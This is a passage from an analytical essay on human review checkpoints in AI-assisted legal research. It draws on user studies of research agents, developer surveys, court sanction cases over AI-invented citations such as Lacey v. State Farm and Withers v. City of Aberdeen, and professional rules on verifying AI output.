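The tool also labels each sentence by its role, such as facts, authority or reasoning, and each judgment as majority, concurring or dissenting. Labelling whole paragraphs worked less well, because one paragraph often mixes several roles. Similar labels at a passage checkpoint could help a lawyer spot a party's argument that the system might mistake for the court's finding. The researchers plan to observe judges and law clerks using the tool, partly to find out whether they recognise a repeat.

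### What users of research agents could not see or change

Santosh and colleagues planned to collect feedback from LexGenie's users on each stage but have not reported any. Evidence on what users want from a staged system therefore has to come from general research agents. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first watched eight frequent users of such agents run a task of their own and asked when they would have liked to step in.

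The users described three problems. They could see that the agent was searching or reading, but often couldn't see what it was searching for or how one step led to the next. When it went off course, they had to wait for the finished report and then start another long run. To check a conclusion, they had to find the source and then search it for the relevant passage. All eight users wanted some way to steer the agent while it worked.

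The researchers built an interface, also called InterDeepResearch, to address these problems. It shows the agent's work as a running account, a diagram of how the steps depend on each other, and cards with the full text of each result. Users can stop the agent at any time, quote an earlier result and send new instructions. They can also select a sentence and have the software trace it back through the agent's notes to the original source. A lawyer could use such a trace at final review to find out whether an error came from a retrieved passage or from the writing.

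Fifteen other frequent users tried the interface and rated it from 1 to 5. They gave it an average of 4.8 for making the research process visible, 4.4 for steering and 4.47 for satisfaction with the results. Pan and colleagues did not have them do the same tasks with an ordinary agent or measure whether their steering made the answers more accurate. The system also did well on two standard tests of research agents, but without any human input.

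One user said that working with the agent had gradually built up trust, so they were confident the final report was truthful. Nobody checked whether this confidence was justified. In the earlier experiment with editable plans, people who took part in the planning were no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

Steering by message is also less certain than a binding edit, because the agent has to interpret the instruction and keep following it. Two of the 15 users asked for more direct control. One wanted to delete specific material the agent had gathered, and the other wanted to edit earlier results. Lawyers at a passage checkpoint would need both abilities, and these requests are a small but useful sign that people outside law want them too.

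### How long agents run before a person steps in

Developers of working AI agents often keep a person closely involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 agents already in use or in a pilot. Of the 60 developers who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

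These figures don't mean that two-thirds of agents have a checkpoint, because a step may be a single search, and an agent that finishes a short task in four steps and hands over the answer would count among the 47%. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely, and teams described limiting the agent's freedom as a way to keep it reliable. An insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. A legal report system with fixed stages would follow the same approach as most of these teams.

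The survey recruited many of its respondents through AI events and professional networks, so they may not be typical, and the data are more than a year old. It recorded what developers chose to do but didn't test whether stopping more often led to better results. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate an agent's output, used by 74% of the 31 developers who answered that question, but the survey didn't measure how many errors the checkers caught.

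In two of the teams, a second model rates its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts review the answers with low ratings. They also review a random sample of the answers with high ratings, which may reveal wrong answers that the model rated highly. Legal systems could copy this practice. For example, lawyers could check a random sample of the document labels that LEXI applies without asking them, to estimate how many are wrong.

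## Court cases and professional rules: what happens when review is relied on

The climate scientists read and edited their AI outline before the assistant wrote from it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, lawyers at two firms produced a brief from an AI-assisted outline without looking up the cases it cited. The case file of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers, which let readers trace how the errors passed from one lawyer to the next.

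### An outline that nobody checked

State Farm had refused to hand over some internal documents, claiming they were confidential legal communications. The court had appointed a retired magistrate judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle such disputes. In April 2025, he asked both sides for a further brief.

Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. A partner at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he put together notes and an outline using Google Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool. He emailed them to two lawyers at K&L Gates without mentioning AI, and one of them wrote the brief.

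| Lawyer | Role | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Made the outline, approved the final draft and had his firm file it | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
| K&L Gates associate | Wrote the brief from the outline and his own research | Someone had already checked the outline's citations |
| K&L Gates partner | Received the outline and gave general comments on the draft | The citation check would happen before filing |

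The associate checked the cases he found himself on Westlaw. He skipped only those from the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. According to the partner who made the outline, the drafting team added most of the brief's authorities, so checking the outline would have taken less time than checking the whole brief.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were invented. Wilner could not confirm two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers that afternoon. Two hours later they sent a new version that corrected those two but still contained about six other AI errors. One of the invented cases, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, was not among the two he had asked about.

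The K&L Gates partner later said he had thought the problem was limited to the two citations Wilner had flagged. If the lawyers had traced those citations back to the outline, they would have had reason to doubt everything else that came from it. Software that records where each authority came from would make such tracing easier, whether a lawyer finds the first error at a checkpoint or in the finished text.

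Wilner wrote that the brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he had come close to putting the false material in a judicial order. He struck the briefs, refused Lacey the documents she wanted, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalise any lawyer individually.

He also noted that the invented authorities were close to the actual law, so a specialist reading the outline for its arguments might have approved it. A list of passages would have been a better safeguard than a list of case names, because a system that must show the text of each authority has no text to show for a case that doesn't exist.

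*Lacey* is good evidence that errors in an outline can get past several lawyers. It is weaker evidence for checkpoints, because the K&L Gates lawyers had the outline for days before the filing and could have checked it at any time. Each lawyer assumed that someone else had checked it or would. A formal checkpoint could encourage the same assumption, with the final reviewer trusting whoever approved the passages.

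### A policy that required verification

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides cited invented cases in their filings. The *Sanctions Order* of June 2026, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, describes how this happened.

The city's lead lawyer cited four cases that did not exist. Most of the training courses she took in 2025 touched on AI, and her firm adopted a policy that year requiring lawyers to independently verify the output of its new research software, but she verified none of it. She told the court that the software covered the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, and then said that it was supposed to cover the region. The opposing lawyer, who worked alone and had no AI policy, cited two invented cases from a drafting program.

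Each brief also carried a local lawyer's signature, but neither lawyer had checked the citations. One had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague. The other had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings without reading them. The judge fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case. She fined the city's lead lawyer $3,500 and the opposing lead lawyer $2,500, and barred both from the district for two years.

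The errors were not hard to find once someone checked. The plaintiff's local lawyer went through every citation in her side's filings and found a fake quotation and further misstatements of the law. In *Lacey*, too, the lawyers produced a detailed list of errors within days of being ordered to review the whole brief. But about two months after apologising at the hearing, the plaintiff's lead lawyer filed in a bankruptcy court two more documents that cited invented authorities.

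A firm's safeguards had also failed in an Alabama case the year before. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that a judge removed three of the firm's lawyers from the case, although the firm had AI policies and controls and had issued repeated internal warnings. Five lawyers had signed the motion. According to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, the judge held three of them responsible and found that the firm had acted reasonably.

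Unlike a policy, checkpoint software can block drafting until a lawyer has opened each passage. It can't make the lawyer read the passages, though, and someone willing to sign a brief without reading it would probably click through them too.

### Two rulings that skipped the usual checks

Judges also rely on final review. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, explained in a letter to the courts' Administrative Office how his chambers had issued a faulty opinion that June. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against chambers policy, and an early draft went onto the public docket before the usual rounds of review. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, described a similar mistake with an order in July. A law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft it, and his chambers issued an early version without reviewing it.

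The first ruling contained quotations that did not exist, and the second referred to parties and allegations unconnected to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. In both cases lawyers for the parties pointed out the errors, and the judges withdrew the rulings.

These incidents don't show whether the chambers' normal review would have caught the errors, because neither draft went through it. A checkpoint on the research might have caught some of them earlier, but it would not have stopped anyone from posting the wrong file.

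Judge Neals put his previously verbal ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review procedure. Judge Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. Given *Withers* and the Butler Snow case, a written policy looks like the weaker measure. Attaching the cases makes it easy to compare the text with its sources, although the attachments include only the cases the draft cites.

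### What case reports leave out

Court records show the errors that review missed or that nobody looked for. If a lawyer deletes an invented case from an outline, or finds one just before filing, no court hears about it. Charlotin's running count of cases involving AI-invented material can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked and corrected. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it knew of such incidents only anecdotally and did not track them systematically nationally.

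The reports also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. A judge can search for a case name in a minute, but a missing authority may go unnoticed, particularly if the other side missed it too. A lawyer who checked but misread a difficult judgment is also less likely to be sanctioned than one who cited a case that doesn't exist. These cases therefore don't show that most AI errors are invented cases, or that most reviewers don't check.

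None of these cases involved a system with a checkpoint, so we can't tell from them whether earlier review would have worked better. They do show that adding people provides little protection unless one of them is specifically assigned to open the sources.

### What the rules require

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Withers*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi judged that inquiry as of when the lawyer signed. Careful earlier work on an outline could count as part of the inquiry, but it would not excuse signing the finished brief without reading it.

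The American Bar Association (ABA) gave its first ethics guidance on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) explains that lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the tools they use, and must not rely on or submit AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. Williams quotes a passage that allows less checking when earlier tests give a lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

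The opinion covers relying on AI output as well as submitting it, so it seems to apply to intermediate outputs. A lawyer who writes a brief from an AI outline relies on the outline before filing anything. But the opinion doesn't require the check to happen at a particular stage, so the lawyers in *Lacey* could probably have met the standard by properly checking the finished brief.

New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, is narrower. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) permits AI in court papers and states that lawyers should not have to disclose its use. The duty of careful review is in a model rule that each court may choose to adopt. Where a court adopts it, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review the paper carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material, and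 their signature certifies that they have done so. A notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) says attorneys in the state's courts must carry out this review, but doesn't mention that the requirement depends on the court. Older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments apply throughout the state.

The model rule applies to a "paper", meaning a document prepared for submission to a court, such as a brief or an affidavit, so it doesn't cover a list of passages or a working outline. The new certification also covers only fabricated or fictitious content. A lawyer could truthfully sign it for a brief that omits a binding decision, although other professional duties might still apply.

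The July 2025 interim guidance from the federal courts' Administrative Office is broader, recommending that judges and their staff verify all AI-generated output. Read literally, that includes research notes and outlines. The guidance is only a recommendation and does not cover the lawyers who appear in court.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let people oversee them and override their output. In legal research, this requirement covers AI used by or for courts and similar dispute-resolution bodies, but not AI used by lawyers advising clients. It will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, following an amendment reported by The National Law Review in July 2026.

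None of these rules specifically requires a lawyer to review passages or an outline before the text is written. That is understandable, because a court sees only the filing and would struggle to enforce a rule about working notes. Without such a requirement, a firm can't rely on a checkpoint to satisfy the rules, however useful it may be.

### Procedure in place of error rates

Williams argues that such rules assume knowledge that lawyers don't have. To match the amount of checking to the risk, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. The New York documents Williams studied contain repeated requests for error rates and independent tests, but the state's bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

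Institutions rely on written policies, training, small private trials and human review. They also tell lawyers to consult specialists or run their own tests of the tools, but specialists have little evidence to draw on, and each small test uses different methods. A firm can document all of this without finding out how many errors remain in its filings.

Williams uses *Withers* as an example, noting that the firm's policy told lawyers to verify the output but not how much verification the tool and task required. The court's order doesn't fit this explanation very well. The city's lawyer verified nothing, which no plausible error rate would have justified. She ignored a clear instruction, and a better one might not have helped. The case more closely fits Williams's doubts about training, since the city's lawyer had already attended courses that covered AI. The judge ordered only the opposing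 lawyer, who had not attended such courses, to take one.

The argument is stronger for errors that even a genuine check can miss. Williams cites a 2026 test of automated citation checkers by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson, who planted errors in legal briefs. The checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Checkers reliably spotted nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. Such a tool would probably have caught the two invented cases in the *Lacey* brief, but the false quotations from real cases might have been harder to catch. A lawyer who knew these results could spend less time confirming that cases exist and more time reading them.

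Omissions are even harder to catch, because a careful reading of the finished text may not reveal them. Williams reports that a New York judge considers AI-assisted filings that ignore controlling appellate decisions a major problem.

Williams's claim that no body of evidence exists outside document review is slightly overstated. Trials such as the one on default judgments offer rough figures for how people perform with a particular tool. But those figures cover one task in one court, and a lawyer couldn't use them to judge how far to trust a case-law report.

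### What a record of kept and rejected passages could show

Williams treats document review as the exception partly because the documents are a fixed set and people can judge a sample of them at reasonable cost. The same is true of a passage checkpoint, at least for the passages the search returned.

Suppose that over 100 research tasks, a firm's software returned 4,000 passages and its lawyers kept 3,000, an acceptance rate of 75%. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate can mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient, and the firm could not tell which from these totals alone.

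Suppose a second lawyer judges random samples of the kept and rejected passages without seeing the first decisions. The second lawyer finds that 10% of the kept passages should have been rejected and 10% of the rejected ones should have been kept. Applying those rates to the full record gives the following estimates.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound passages | 2,700 | 100 | 2,800 |
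| Bad passages | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |

The lawyers kept 2,700 of 2,800 sound passages, or 96%, and removed 900 of 1,200 bad ones, or 75%. These are the two rates needed to measure appropriate reliance at a passage checkpoint. The record of these decisions is evidence of how well the review worked only if someone else independently checks a sample. Even then, the estimates would be rough, because the document review studies found that experienced reviewers often disagree about relevance.

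The record is much less informative about omissions. If the lawyers also added 150 relevant passages that the search had missed, the search's recall was at most 2,800 ÷ 2,950, or 95%. It could be lower, because the total excludes relevant passages that both the software and the lawyers missed. A record of the decisions by Blair and Maron's lawyers would also have looked reassuring.

A record could also help after something goes wrong. According to Williams, the New York judge Gerald Lebovits concluded in the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* that process evidence, such as draft histories and prompt logs, is all that courts have for now. In *Lacey*, a log of who had opened each authority could have spared Wilner some of the work of reconstructing events from sworn statements. The log would have helped him assign responsibility, but it would not have made the brief more accurate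 unless someone had looked at the log before filing.

Lawyers may hesitate to keep such detailed records if an opponent might obtain them. Williams notes that at least one New York court has given a litigant's AI prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material. A record of decisions about retrieved passages might be protected in a similar way, but that is uncertain.

Deletions would be the most sensitive entries in the log. Professional conduct rules require lawyers to tell the court about controlling authority that they know is directly against their client, if the other side hasn't cited it. If a lawyer removed such a decision from the list, the log would prove that the lawyer had seen it. That might discourage lawyers from deleting selectively, or from keeping the log.
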